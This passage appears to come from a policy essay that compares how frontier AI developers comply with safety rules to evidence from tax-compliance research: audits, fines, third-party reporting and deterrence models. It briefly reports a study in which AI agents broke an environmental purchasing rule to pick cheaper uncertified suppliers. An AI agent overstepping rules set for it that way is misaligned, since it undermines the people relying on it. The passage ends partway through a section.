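# Enforcement Power and Trust in Getting AI Developers to Comply with Safety Rules

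## Safety duties of AI developers and the comparison with tax

When an AI company says its new model is safe to release, a regulator can either believe the company or check the claim and punish the company if the claim is false. Checking takes staff, expertise and access that a public authority may not have. Believing the company avoids that work but is risky if the company is careless or dishonest. Most regulators take a position between the two. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor, calls its own middle position "trust but verify".

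Tax authorities have faced the same choice for much longer and in far more cases. Since the 1970s, economists and psychologists have studied what makes people and companies pay the tax they owe, including the chance of an audit, the size of the fine, fair treatment by officials, and trust in the government that spends the money. AI regulation is too new to have a comparable record, which is why this section looks at tax.

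### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but definitions of the frontier differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. California's Senate Bill 53, published in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses a computing threshold instead. It covers models whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before training starts, a company can estimate its computing needs more easily than its model's test scores. But a model trained with less computing power than the threshold could come close to the frontier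 and still fall outside the law.

Many of these companies publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42.

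A company's safety duties usually depend on what its models can do. The company picks a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and treats it as a threshold. It tests its models against that threshold at set times. If a model comes close, the company tightens security around the model's weights (the learned numbers, which a thief could copy) and adds safeguards against misuse. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company holds the model back.

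Not every framework has all of these elements. All twelve include safeguards for released models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and gave them a median score of about 18%. A company that adopted the best current practices of all its peers would have scored 54%. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these still sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

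### Company policy, voluntary commitment and law

A safety duty can come from a developer's own policy, from a promise it has made in public, or from the law.

A company policy is a rule that the company writes for itself and can rewrite. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. These policies change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

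A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that the law does not require a company to make. For example, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks.

Legal duties are newer. Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against these providers since 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

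These categories overlap. Anthropic published the first safety framework, eleven companies followed, and lawmakers then built on those frameworks, as the research centre GovAI describes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. California's legislators left the content largely to the developers. Each developer defines its own thresholds and is then legally bound by them, so the same sentence in a framework can be both company policy and a legal duty. In February 2026, five months after California enacted the law, Anthropic (2026) still called its policy a "voluntary framework".

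Penalizing a company for breaking its own safety rules gives it a reason to write looser ones, or to keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. OpenAI now has a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with the law, and a Preparedness Framework, which also covers internal practices that go beyond legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI presents the split as a way to explain its practices, and it may be no more than that, but a regulator still has to know which promises it can enforce.

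### Self-reporting and audits

Income tax commonly depends on self-reporting. Taxpayers work out and declare their own earnings and pay accordingly, and the tax authority accepts most returns without a close look. It checks mainly through audits, which examine a taxpayer's records and declarations. *Voluntary Tax Compliance*, a chapter of the book *Can the Public Be Trusted?*, describes audits ranging from a query about one item to a review of everything a business owns and earns, with the supporting documents. Tax authorities increasingly use software to pick out the returns most likely to be wrong. Audits recover unpaid tax, but much of their value is that people who are never audited file more honestly because they think they might be.

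A frontier developer reports on its own safety much as a taxpayer reports their own income. It runs the tests, decides what the results mean and publishes a summary. The two cases are similar because the developer knows more than the authority, safety costs the developer money, and checks are expensive.

Just as a shopkeeper knows how much cash went through the till, a developer knows how an unreleased model behaved in testing and whether managers overruled the safety staff. Outsiders mostly do not know these things, and Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators could only send questions to a model and read the answers, as an ordinary customer can. In March 2026, before the EU's AI Office had enforcement powers, one of its officials complained that the larger providers were hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the law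 already required (reported in Bertuzzi (2026), *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming. There is also a gap in expertise. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out one argument for licensing private bodies to oversee AI, that legislators and agencies understand these systems less well than the companies building them.

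The simplest resemblance between safety duties and tax is that noncompliance saves money. A taxpayer keeps the income they hide, and a developer that tests less saves staff time and may release sooner, in a market where months matter. Brundage and colleagues describe the result as a form of adverse selection, in which responsible developers bear higher safety costs while less careful ones can make similar claims for less. Responsible developers are in the same position as an honest shop competing with one that does not declare its sales. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that future AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. That would reduce the cost of documentation but do little about the cost of holding back a finished model.

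Finally, checking takes resources that are scarce for every authority, so tax offices ration their audits. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from one where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to one where the auditor can rule out significant deception. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible, and they doubted that most governments could hire and keep enough specialists to do the audits themselves. Audit requirements also face political opposition. An early version of Senate Bill 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but its backers removed the requirement to meet objections, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

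### The letter of a rule and its purpose

Taxpayers and AI developers can both defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking it. Tax lawyers distinguish evasion, which is illegal, from avoidance, which reduces the bill by lawful means. The classic American case on the limits of avoidance is *Gregory v. Helvering*. Evelyn Gregory wanted to take valuable shares out of a company she owned without paying tax on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it within days and received the shares as if from a corporate reorganisation, which the law taxed more lightly. Each step matched the wording of the statute, but in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that she owed the tax anyway because the second company had no business purpose.

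Avoidance matters for this comparison because large companies are good at it. *Voluntary Tax Compliance* describes a study in which Scott Dyreng and colleagues followed 2,077 firms over ten years and found that some could keep their tax rates low for long periods. An authority that looks only for false statements on tax returns would miss much of what such companies do to lower their taxes.

In the AI example, by contrast, the company broke the letter of a rule but, by its own account, served the rule's purpose. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and listed several places where it had missed the "full letter" of the requirements. The policy called for tests every three months, and the latest round had finished three days late. Anthropic (2026) says on its log of policy changes that the delay gave staff time to improve their methods for drawing out what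 the model could do, and so produced better tests. The company then lengthened the interval to six months.

According to the same review, some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A test without them can understate how dangerous a model is, even if it is run on schedule. Anthropic judged the risk of a large understatement to be low, which may be correct, but the company was assessing its own lapse.

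Regulators cannot solve the problem by drafting more carefully. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that precise rules encourage companies to tick boxes and exploit the wording, while broad principles let companies decide for themselves what counts as compliance. It favours making developers responsible for developing safety practices, in close collaboration with the regulator, because developers have the knowledge. Vague wording also makes commitments hard to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found many commitments so loosely phrased that an outsider could not determine whether the company had kept them.

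### Tax research from fines to trust

Modern research on tax compliance starts with a 1972 model by the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo, who treated the taxpayer as someone placing a bet. In the version that *Income Tax Evasion Dynamics* (2011) sets out, a person with true income W declares an amount X and pays tax on it at rate θ. With probability p an audit uncovers the rest, and the authority charges a higher, penal rate π on it. The taxpayer chooses X to maximise expected utility:

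EU = (1 − p) · U(W − θX) + p · U(W − θX − π(W − X))

Someone who cares only about the average outcome hides all their income whenever the chance of detection times the penal rate, pπ, is smaller than the tax rate, θ. With a tax rate of 30% and a penal rate of 60%, declaring income is the better choice only if the chance of detection is above one half. People who dislike risk will declare more, which is how the model allows for partial evasion. Tax authorities audit far fewer than half of all returns, yet many people pay in full, partly because employers and banks report wages and interest to the authorities.

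From the 1990s, researchers increasingly studied how taxpayers view the tax authority. In 1990, Keith Snavely concluded that policies built on service and shared values reduced evasion more than coercive policies did. Lars Feld and Bruno Frey wrote about how officials treat taxpayers in "Trust breeds trust" in 2002. Erich Kirchler, Michael Wenzel and others then distinguished the power of an authority from trust in it. According to the summary of this work in *Voluntary Tax Compliance*, people who trust the authority tend to comply willingly, while people who mainly see its power comply because they feel forced to. The later research added to the earlier model without overturning it, since the same chapter also reports consistent evidence that audits raise compliance. However, where audits remain possible, the chapter notes, nobody can be sure that a cooperative taxpayer is acting from trust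 alone.

### Applying the research to AI

No published study appears to apply this evidence to frontier developers, though several come close. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested theories of deterrence and legitimacy on AI agents, which had to follow an environmental rule while buying from a list on which certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Compliance differed by 46 percentage points between models, but the study tested the models, not the companies that made them. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites Allingham and Sandmo in a study of auditing language models and disclaims any conclusion about real regulators. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a tax on AI, partly because tax authorities already hold records against which they could check AI firms' filings. This proposal would use the tax system itself rather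 than lessons from how taxpayers behave.

Other work models the decision to comply without tax data. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) treats users, developers and regulators as players in a game, and notes that earlier models of AI races had not considered how regulation affects companies' compliance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a calculation similar to the 1972 model for organisations that hold personal data under Indian law. If compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, and penalties and lost reputation would cost 3.5 billion, complying is cheaper once the chance of both a breach and a sanction passes about 3%. The inference from these illustrative numbers is that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than a higher fine.

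Even Brundage and colleagues, who looked to other industries for lessons, drew on food and product safety, aviation and similar safety-critical engineering, security testing and financial auditing, but not tax. The comparison with tax is therefore an argument by analogy. Whether frontier developers respond to audits, fines and fair treatment as taxpayers do is an open question, which the following sections examine using the developers' record.

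## Audit threat: when the risk of being caught changes behaviour

An audit threat is the belief that an audit may uncover a breach and that punishment will follow. Economists analyse it by assuming that people compare what they would gain by breaking a rule with the punishment they can expect. Gary Becker applied this idea to crime in 1968, and Allingham and Sandmo's 1972 model extended it to income tax.

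The sum is easiest to follow for a single euro of tax. Suppose a taxpayer hides just enough income to save €1. The authority finds out with probability p, and then collects the missing euro plus a fine of θ euros. (Here θ is the size of the fine as a multiple of the evaded tax, not the tax rate.) Compared with an honest return, the taxpayer is €1 better off if nobody notices and θ euros worse off otherwise. The expected gain from cheating is therefore

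(1 − p) · 1 − p · θ = 1 − p(1 + θ)

A risk-neutral taxpayer, who cares only about the average outcome, gains by reporting honestly only if p(1 + θ) exceeds 1, where p is the chance of detection and θ is the fine as a multiple of the evaded tax. If the fine equals the evaded tax, the chance of detection has to be above 50%. If the authority catches 5% of evaders, the fine has to be more than 19 times the evaded tax.

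Actual fines are far below that. In *How Do Firms Respond to Risk-based Tax Audits?*, Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues (2024) apply the same model to companies in Finland, where the usual surcharge for an incorrect return is 10%, rising to between 15% and 50% in more serious cases. If those percentages apply to the evaded tax, the 50% surcharge deters a risk-neutral company only when detection is more than 67% likely, and the 10% surcharge only above 91%. The worst offences can also lead to criminal prosecution, so some evaders risk more than a surcharge.

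Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, notes that the condition for hiding at least some income is the same however cautious the taxpayer is, because the risk on a very small hidden amount is negligible. Caution limits how much a person hides. Sandmo also points out that the model treats discovery as conviction, whereas a court may reject the tax authority's figures.

### Why most people pay anyway

Taken literally, the model implies that almost everyone who can cheat does. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits about 1% of self-employed people a year (Beer, Kasper and colleagues, 2019, *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*). At that rate, the fine would have to be more than 99 times the evaded tax to deter cheating. Yet the IRS estimates that individuals underreported only 16.7% of the tax they owed between 2014 and 2016. In older IRS estimates based on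 audits, about six in ten taxpayers owed nothing more than they had paid, and 12% of taxpayers accounted for 86.5% of the unpaid tax.

Sandmo offers several explanations. People act on the risk they perceive, which surveys suggest may be much higher than the actual audit rate. Employees' real risk of being caught is also far above average, because their employers report their wages to the tax authority. The low audit rate matters mainly to people whose income nobody else reports.

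The remaining explanation is that people have reasons besides the fine not to cheat. They may dread the disgrace of exposure, or feel guilty even if nobody ever finds out. Sandmo adds this guilt to the model as a "conscience tax": the taxpayer evades only if the expected saving outweighs the discomfort. The model then predicts that fewer people will cheat, but it still predicts that those who already cheat will hide less when the risk of detection rises. The useful test of the model is therefore whether people change their behaviour when the audit risk changes.

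### The Minnesota letters

In January 1995, the Minnesota Department of Revenue told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers by letter that it would closely examine the state and federal returns they were about to file, and that it might look at earlier years too if it found irregularities. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared the change in their reported income and tax since the previous year with the change among similar taxpayers who got no letter. Because recipients knew about the examination before they filed, the comparison measures the effect of the threat rather than the effect of going through an audit.

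Among people with incomes up to $100,000, who made up 97% of taxpayers, those who received the threat reported on average $1,131 more income than the control group and paid $87 more state tax, both increases of about 6%. The sample overrepresented low earners and business owners. When Coleman reweighted it to match the population, the tax effect fell to $41 and was no longer statistically significant, although the balance due at filing, a more precise measure, still showed an increase.

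Most of the response came from people who had income they could hide. Taxpayers with business or farm income who also paid estimated tax (quarterly instalments on income from which no employer withholds tax) paid $186 more, an increase of almost 10%. The rest paid $36 more. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) analysed the same experiment and found no statistically significant effect among people without business or farm income. This fits the model well, because a letter can do little to raise the risk of detection for someone whose employer has already reported their wages.

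Among recipients with incomes above $100,000, however, Blumenthal and colleagues found that reported tax fell sharply relative to the control group. The size of the fall is uncertain. This part of the sample was small and its incomes varied widely from year to year, so Coleman's comparison of averages showed no detectable effect, while a test that extreme values do not distort showed a modest negative one. High earners also did not all react in the same way. About 21% of recipients declared additions to their income, compared with 13% of the control group.

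An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998), suggested that the result can be explained by treating an audit as a negotiation. A wealthy person's tax bill can depend on judgements, such as what an asset is worth, and someone who expects to bargain over them has a reason to start with a low figure and give ground later. A frontier developer is more like these taxpayers than like a self-employed plumber, because it has lawyers and its duties involve many judgement calls. If it knew it would be examined, it might submit the most favourable defensible reading of its test results and leave the regulator to argue for a stricter one.

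The department tried gentler methods at the same time. It offered 3,448 taxpayers extra help by telephone, but only 14% called and the offer had no net effect on tax paid. This was a weak test, since the department's phone service had improved for everybody that year. The department also sent two kinds of letter without any threat, each to about 20,000 people. The one explaining what taxes pay for made no detectable difference, while the one correcting the belief that many Minnesotans cheat had a modest positive effect.

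### How companies respond to audit risk

Companies can plan for audits in ways that most individuals cannot, and the evidence on them is less clear. Jeffrey Hoopes, Devan Mescall and Jeffrey Pittman (2012) found that when the probability of an IRS audit rose from 19% to 37%, companies' cash tax rates (the tax they actually paid as a share of profits) were almost two percentage points higher. This fits the model, but it is a correlation, not an experimental result.

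*Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) found an apparently opposite effect. After an audit ended, US corporations gradually became more aggressive about reducing their tax for a few years, then sharply less so. An earlier presentation of the project, *The Impact of Legal Enforcement* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2013), reports 8 million observations from 1996 to 2009, about 250,000 of them connected to an audit. Large companies pay higher tax rates and also face more audits, so comparing companies with one another made audits look beneficial. The pattern reversed when the researchers compared each company with its own past.

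The two findings are compatible because Hoopes and colleagues measured the risk of a future audit, while DeBacker and colleagues measured what happens after an audit ends. Companies that faced repeated audits went about 3.9 years between them. Their risk is therefore lower just after an audit and rises as the next one approaches, and a company that knows this can be expected to adjust its tax behaviour to match. The 2013 presentation also reports that companies paid higher tax rates when the IRS was more likely to audit similar companies, which agrees with the finding by Hoopes and colleagues.

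Other studies of the aftermath conflict with this picture. Harju and colleagues compared audited Finnish companies with unaudited ones that had followed the same path for the previous four years. Audited companies' reported profits rose by 12% and stayed higher for the five-year follow-up, mostly because of companies in which the auditors had found errors. The audits uncovered an average of €24,000 in unpaid tax per company, and better reporting afterwards brought in about €9,000 more. In the United States, Ga-Young Choi and Alex Kim studied 3,284 companies and found higher tax payments for up to three years after an audit, peaking during the audit and the first year after it. According to Bayes Business School's *Tax audits cast a lingering chill over targeted firms, study suggests*, the same companies cut investment by 3.2% during an audit and by 4.1% in the next three years.

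The Finnish study is better designed than the 2015 study for judging what an audit does because it compares audited companies with unaudited ones, a difference Harju and colleagues point out. But its method drops the largest companies, the ones most like a frontier developer, because the authority audits them so often that no unaudited company resembles them. It is still unsettled whether an audit gives a large company better habits or a few years of relative safety from another audit.

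A company can also respond to the audit threat by keeping its reported size below the level at which audits become more likely. *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds* (DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari, 2025) examined an IRS rule of thumb under which, from 2004, corporations with at least $10 million in assets faced a much higher audit rate than those just below that line. The gap reached 17 percentage points in 2004. In 2004 and 2005, an unusually large number of companies reported assets just under $10 million. Companies near the line reported about $0.5 million less than they otherwise would have, or about 5% of their assets. When the gap in audit rates became small again in 2009 and 2010, the bunching disappeared.

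Larger corporations also had to file a detailed new form from 2004, so they may have been bunching to avoid the form rather than audits. To check this, the researchers looked at S corporations, whose profits are taxed in the hands of their shareholders. These companies had to file the form from 2006 but had low audit rates on both sides of the line, and they did not bunch when the requirement began. They did bunch somewhat in 2008 and 2009, which weakens the argument, though the gap in their audit rates was also widest then. The audit rate is still the better explanation, because the form stayed in place while the bunching among ordinary corporations came and went.

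Companies below the line had about the same effective tax rates as those above it, so they were not obviously hiding anything. An audit was simply expensive, with an average adjustment of about $50,000 and perhaps $6,700 in staff time, so an extra ten percentage points of audit risk cost about $5,670 a year. It was not fully clear from the data whether companies stayed smaller or only reported smaller figures.

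AI laws also use size thresholds, such as those for computing and revenue in California's Senate Bill 53. A developer far above both thresholds cannot avoid them, but one that expects to land close to the computing threshold has a reason to stay just below it. If it did, the audit threat would have reduced the size of the training run without necessarily making the developer more careful about safety.

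### How inspection can backfire

Most studies, including a Danish experiment with random audits, find that audits improve later compliance. Researchers have proposed different reasons for the exceptions.

One is that people who have just had an audit think another is unlikely soon. Psychologists call this the bomb-crater effect, after the belief that a second bomb will not land in the same crater. In laboratory games, players earn money, declare some of it for tax and face audits at random, so one audit does not make the next any less likely. Players nevertheless often declare less after an audit. Some may be trying to recover money they have just lost in fines, but this cannot fully explain the decline. *Sequences of audits tax compliance and taxpaying strategies* (Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues, 2009) reports a decline even among players whom the audit had found honest.

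The drop in compliance after an audit may be smaller than it looks. In *Does the “bomb crater” effect really exist?*, Kasper and Alm found that audits had no strong effect overall. Players who had declared everything tended to declare less in the next round whether or not they had been audited. Someone at 100% can only move down, so part of the apparent effect is ordinary variation. Companies, by contrast, may be right to think another audit is unlikely soon, since the corporations that DeBacker and colleagues followed had 3.9 years between audits. A regulator with few inspectors has the same problem if it inspects developers in turn. It could avoid this by sometimes reinspecting a company soon after an inspection.

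Audits can also teach people what auditors miss. The risk of detection is the chance of an audit multiplied by the share of hidden income that an audit finds. Early research estimated the detection rate of senior tax examiners at about 50%. An evader who is audited but not caught learns that audits find less than they feared.

Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* reports a laboratory experiment with 333 participants that varied how much of the undeclared income an audit would uncover. A laboratory suits this test because a tax office does not know how much income its own audits have missed. Participants declared a larger share of their income after an audit that found everything and a smaller share after one that missed some, and this pattern continued over several audits. Participants who had been relatively compliant reacted most strongly, while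 those who had been hiding more did not clearly change.

Evidence from real audits supports the same conclusion, with some complications. The IRS now conducts about 85% of its audits of individuals by post, at an average cost of $564 each, compared with $6,418 for an audit in person. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compared the later returns of over 3,000 self-employed people audited in person and almost 14,000 audited by post with those of 360,000 who were not audited. It separated audits that began before the person filed the next year's return from those that began after.

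| Type and timing of audit | Change in reported tax afterwards |
|---|---|
| In person, before the next return | +42% on average over two years |
| In person, after the next return | about +21% |
| By post, before the next return | −3% in the first year, −6% in the second |
| By post, after the next return | +26% in the first year |

The early postal audits made reporting slightly worse, while the late ones improved it. Beer and colleagues leave the cause open. The shallowness of postal audits may be part of the reason, since in one survey most people who had been through one denied having been audited at all. It cannot be the full explanation, because the late postal audits were just as impersonal. In-person audits raised reported tax both early and late, which makes them the safer choice where the authority can afford them.

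This matters for AI because most of the outside examinations of models that Brundage and colleagues described were also shallow, limited to questions and answers. A developer that had skipped an internal test could pass such an examination and learn that examiners do not look at its test records. A weak inspection might therefore be worse than none, although nobody has measured this in AI companies.

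The third explanation is crowding out, in which a penalty or control weakens a person's own reasons to comply. The best-known study is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa for twenty weeks. After the first four weeks, six of the centres began charging 10 shekels to parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled, and they did not return to their earlier level when the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation was that parents had felt an obligation to the staff until the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

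In tax, the figures most often read as evidence of crowding out come from the 2019 paper by Beer and colleagues. They matched 2,453 self-employed people, audited on their 2007 returns, with similar people drawn from 6,922 who were not audited. Those whose audit led to an extra tax bill reported 64% more taxable income than their matches after one year and 44% more after three. Those whose audit found nothing reported 15% less after one year and 21% less after three. Overall, reported income still rose by roughly 10% in the first year, or 15% in the version later published in a journal.

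The second group contains evaders whom the auditors failed to catch, and who had just learned that evasion is safe. The researchers mention that honest people in the group may also have felt insulted by the audit, particularly if they saw it as disproportionate, which is a question of fair treatment. Kasper and Alm could tell honest participants from evaders in their laboratory. Participants who had declared all their income in every round before their first audit did not declare less because of it. For tax audits, then, there is better evidence that evaders learn what auditors miss than there is for crowding out.

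The day-care result depended on a fine small enough for parents to treat as a price, and large companies can face fines like that too. If a developer's managers can estimate what a breach would cost and the company can afford it, they may skip a safety test and include the fine in the launch budget.

### Whether a developer gains by skipping a test

Suppose that a developer's safety framework requires a test that would delay the release of a new model. Skipping the test gives the company a head start worth G. If the regulator finds out, it imposes a fine F. For a company that cares only about the expected outcome, complying pays when

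pF ≥ G

A caught tax evader has to pay the unpaid tax as well as the fine, which is why p(1 + θ) includes the 1. A caught developer keeps its head start, because nobody can give its competitors back the months they lost. A fine of a given size therefore deters the developer less than it deters the taxpayer.

The EU AI Act caps fines for model providers at 3% of annual turnover, which is €600 million for a hypothetical company with turnover of €20 billion. If the head start is worth a hypothetical €300 million and the company would face the maximum fine, complying pays only when p is at least 300/600, or 50%. If a caught developer also had to give up the €300 million, as a taxpayer would, the threshold would fall to 33%.

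A p of 50% is hard to reach, because p is the chance that three things all happen. The regulator has to examine the release, the examination has to reveal that the test is missing, and the full fine has to survive an appeal. If each step has an 80% chance, p is only 51%. If examiners found half of the breaches in the releases they examined, the same rate as in the early estimate for senior tax examiners, the regulator would have to examine every release and win every case to reach 50%.

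The calculation also assumes the maximum fine. A fine of 1% of turnover would be €200 million, which is less than the head start is worth, so complying would cost more than breaking the rules even if detection were certain.

An order to withdraw the model adds a second loss, W, so complying pays when p(F + W) ≥ G. If the model earns €200 million a month after running costs and the order keeps it off the market for three months, W is €600 million. The company then stands to lose €1.2 billion if caught, and the chance of detection needed to make complying pay falls from 50% to 25%.

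Another advantage of a withdrawal order over a fine is that its cost rises with the value of the model. If the model were twice as profitable, the value of the head start and the lost sales would both double, but the company's turnover, and therefore the maximum fine, would stay the same.

| Sanction | Chance of detection needed, head start worth €300 million | Chance of detection needed, head start worth €600 million |
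|---|---|---|
| Fine of €600 million | 50% | 100% |
| Fine and three-month withdrawal | 25% | 33% |

With a fine alone, companies are most tempted and least deterred when their models are most valuable. The withdrawal order largely corrects this if the company believes the regulator would use it, but a regulator may hesitate to switch off a model that many businesses depend on. If the company in the first column expected an order in only one of every three detected cases, the expected loss would be €800 million and the threshold would go back up to 37.5%. An order in the first weeks after release also takes away part of the company's head start, while one that comes after competitors have caught up leaves that gain intact.

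The sum leaves out some reasons to comply that could be decisive, such as damage to the developer's reputation, or managers and engineers who would refuse to skip the test whatever the odds. These work like Sandmo's conscience tax and lower the chance of detection that the regulator needs. Other omissions raise it. If the developer believes a competitor is about to release a similar model, G may be far larger than it would have estimated a month earlier.

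Developers also act on their own estimate of the risk of being caught, and they have little to base it on. The IRS publishes its audit rates for companies of different sizes every year, and Hoopes and colleagues found in a survey that many managers use such figures to judge their risk. AI regulators have no comparable history, so their first few inspections are likely to strongly influence what developers expect. If an early inspection missed a breach, the company that committed it would know and could lower its estimate of the risk.

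## What a regulator can learn without the company's help

By the time most people file a tax return, their employer, bank and pension fund have already sent the main figures to the tax authority. Such third-party information, which comes from someone other than the regulated party, makes evasion more likely to be detected even without an audit. A large experiment in Denmark suggests that it is the main reason evasion there is so low. AI regulators have much less third-party information, and it rarely covers the facts that matter most.

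### The Danish audit experiment

In 2007 the Danish tax authority, SKAT, began an experiment on about 42,800 taxpayers (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*). SKAT picked half of the taxpayers at random and audited their returns without warning. Examiners checked every item, which took up 21% of SKAT's audit resources that year. SKAT did not audit the other half, even if a return looked suspicious. The people it audited did not know they were part of a study.

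The auditors found that people had hidden about 1.8% of their net income. Third parties had reported 95% of all income to SKAT, and the evasion rate on that income was 0.3%. Taxpayers reported the other 5% themselves, and the evasion rate there was 37%. That 5% accounted for 87% of the evasion the auditors found.

The 37% figure may exaggerate the problem. Self-reported income includes losses and deductions that nearly cancel the gains, so the hidden amount looks large beside a small net total. The contrast remains even without the losses and deductions.

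| Type of income | Share hidden when a third party reports it | Share hidden when only the taxpayer reports it |
|---|---|---|
| All net income | 0.3% | 37% |
| Positive items only | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| Self-employment income | 0.9% | 11.6% |

The figures for self-employment help to rule out another explanation, that people who work for themselves are more willing to cheat. Some of their customers, such as firms that hire contractors, report the payments to SKAT. Self-employed people hid less than 1% of that income and almost 12% of the rest.

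Sex, age, marital status, church membership, home ownership and similar personal characteristics together explained about 2% of the variation in whether auditors corrected a person's return. The presence and size of self-reported income explained about 17%.

In the second stage, in 2008, SKAT randomly divided employees from both halves of the sample into three groups, and wrote to two of them a month before the filing deadline. It told one group that it would certainly audit their next return, and another that it would audit half of the people in their group. The third group got no letter. Danish taxpayers receive a return that SKAT has already filled in with third-party information, so any change they make to it is self-reported. Among people without a letter, 13.4% changed their net income. The letters raised that share by 1.65 percentage points, almost entirely through corrections that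 increased the tax due. Letters announcing a certain audit had about twice the effect of those announcing a 50% chance.

The 2007 audits also led people to report more income the next year. The audited half raised their reported net income by 2,554 kroner (about $500) more than the unaudited half did, a difference equal to 45% of the average amount the audits had uncovered. Self-reported income made up 91% of that difference. The letters had less effect on people whom SKAT had audited the year before, probably because they already thought the risk was high.

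### Why a low audit rate can be enough

The basic model of evasion treats the chance of detection as the same for all income. Kleven and colleagues let it depend on how much the taxpayer declares and how much others have already reported. Suppose an electrician earns 400,000 kroner in wages and 20,000 in cash from weekend jobs. If he declares less than 400,000, SKAT's computers will almost certainly find the mismatch with his employer's report. Above 400,000, the chance of detection drops steeply because nobody has told SKAT about the cash. If he cares only about money, he declares all his wages and hides some or all of the cash. Even if he hides all the income that only he could report, he evades tax on less than 5% of his total income.

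In the model, it pays to hide another krone as long as

p(1 + θ)(1 + ε) < 1

As before, p is the chance of detection and θ is the fine as a multiple of the evaded tax. The new term, ε, is the percentage by which p rises when the hidden amount grows by 1%. It matters because hiding one more krone also raises the chance of detection for every krone already hidden.

Suppose that p is 5% and the fine equals the evaded tax. Without ε, the left side is only 0.1, and the model predicts much more cheating. But if hiding 1% more income raises the chance of detection by 9%, from 5% to 5.45%, then ε is 9, the left side reaches 1, and the taxpayer hides no more income. Compliance can therefore be high with a low audit rate and a modest fine, even among people without a conscience.

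Kleven and colleagues concluded that overall tax evasion is low because people are unable, rather than unwilling, to cheat, though they accept that guilt and social norms may also play some part. Their figures are lower bounds because they count only the evasion auditors detected. Auditors are most likely to miss untraceable cash payments, so the true gap in evasion between self-reported and third-party-reported income is probably wider.

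A more serious limit is that the experiment randomised the audits and letters but not the third-party reporting. People might report wages more honestly for some reason other than the reporting. Evasion was also low on self-employment income that customers had reported, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

### Paper trails in Chile and audits that wear off

*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) studied companies that pay value added tax (VAT) in Chile. A Chilean company pays VAT on its sales minus its purchases, so it wants a receipt for everything it buys, and each receipt also records the seller's sale. The paper trail ends with the consumer, who has no VAT bill to reduce and so no reason to ask for a receipt.

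The tax authority sent letters suggesting a possible audit to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, while about 307,000 others received none. The median VAT payment rose by about 12% at first, and the effect took about 15 months to disappear. Among firms that sold both to consumers and to other businesses, the letter raised by 1.33 percentage points the share that reported higher consumer sales than a year earlier. For sales to other businesses, the increase was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. An audit would find evasion more easily in sales to businesses, where receipts exist, so the weak response suggests that firms had already been reporting those sales more honestly than their sales to consumers.

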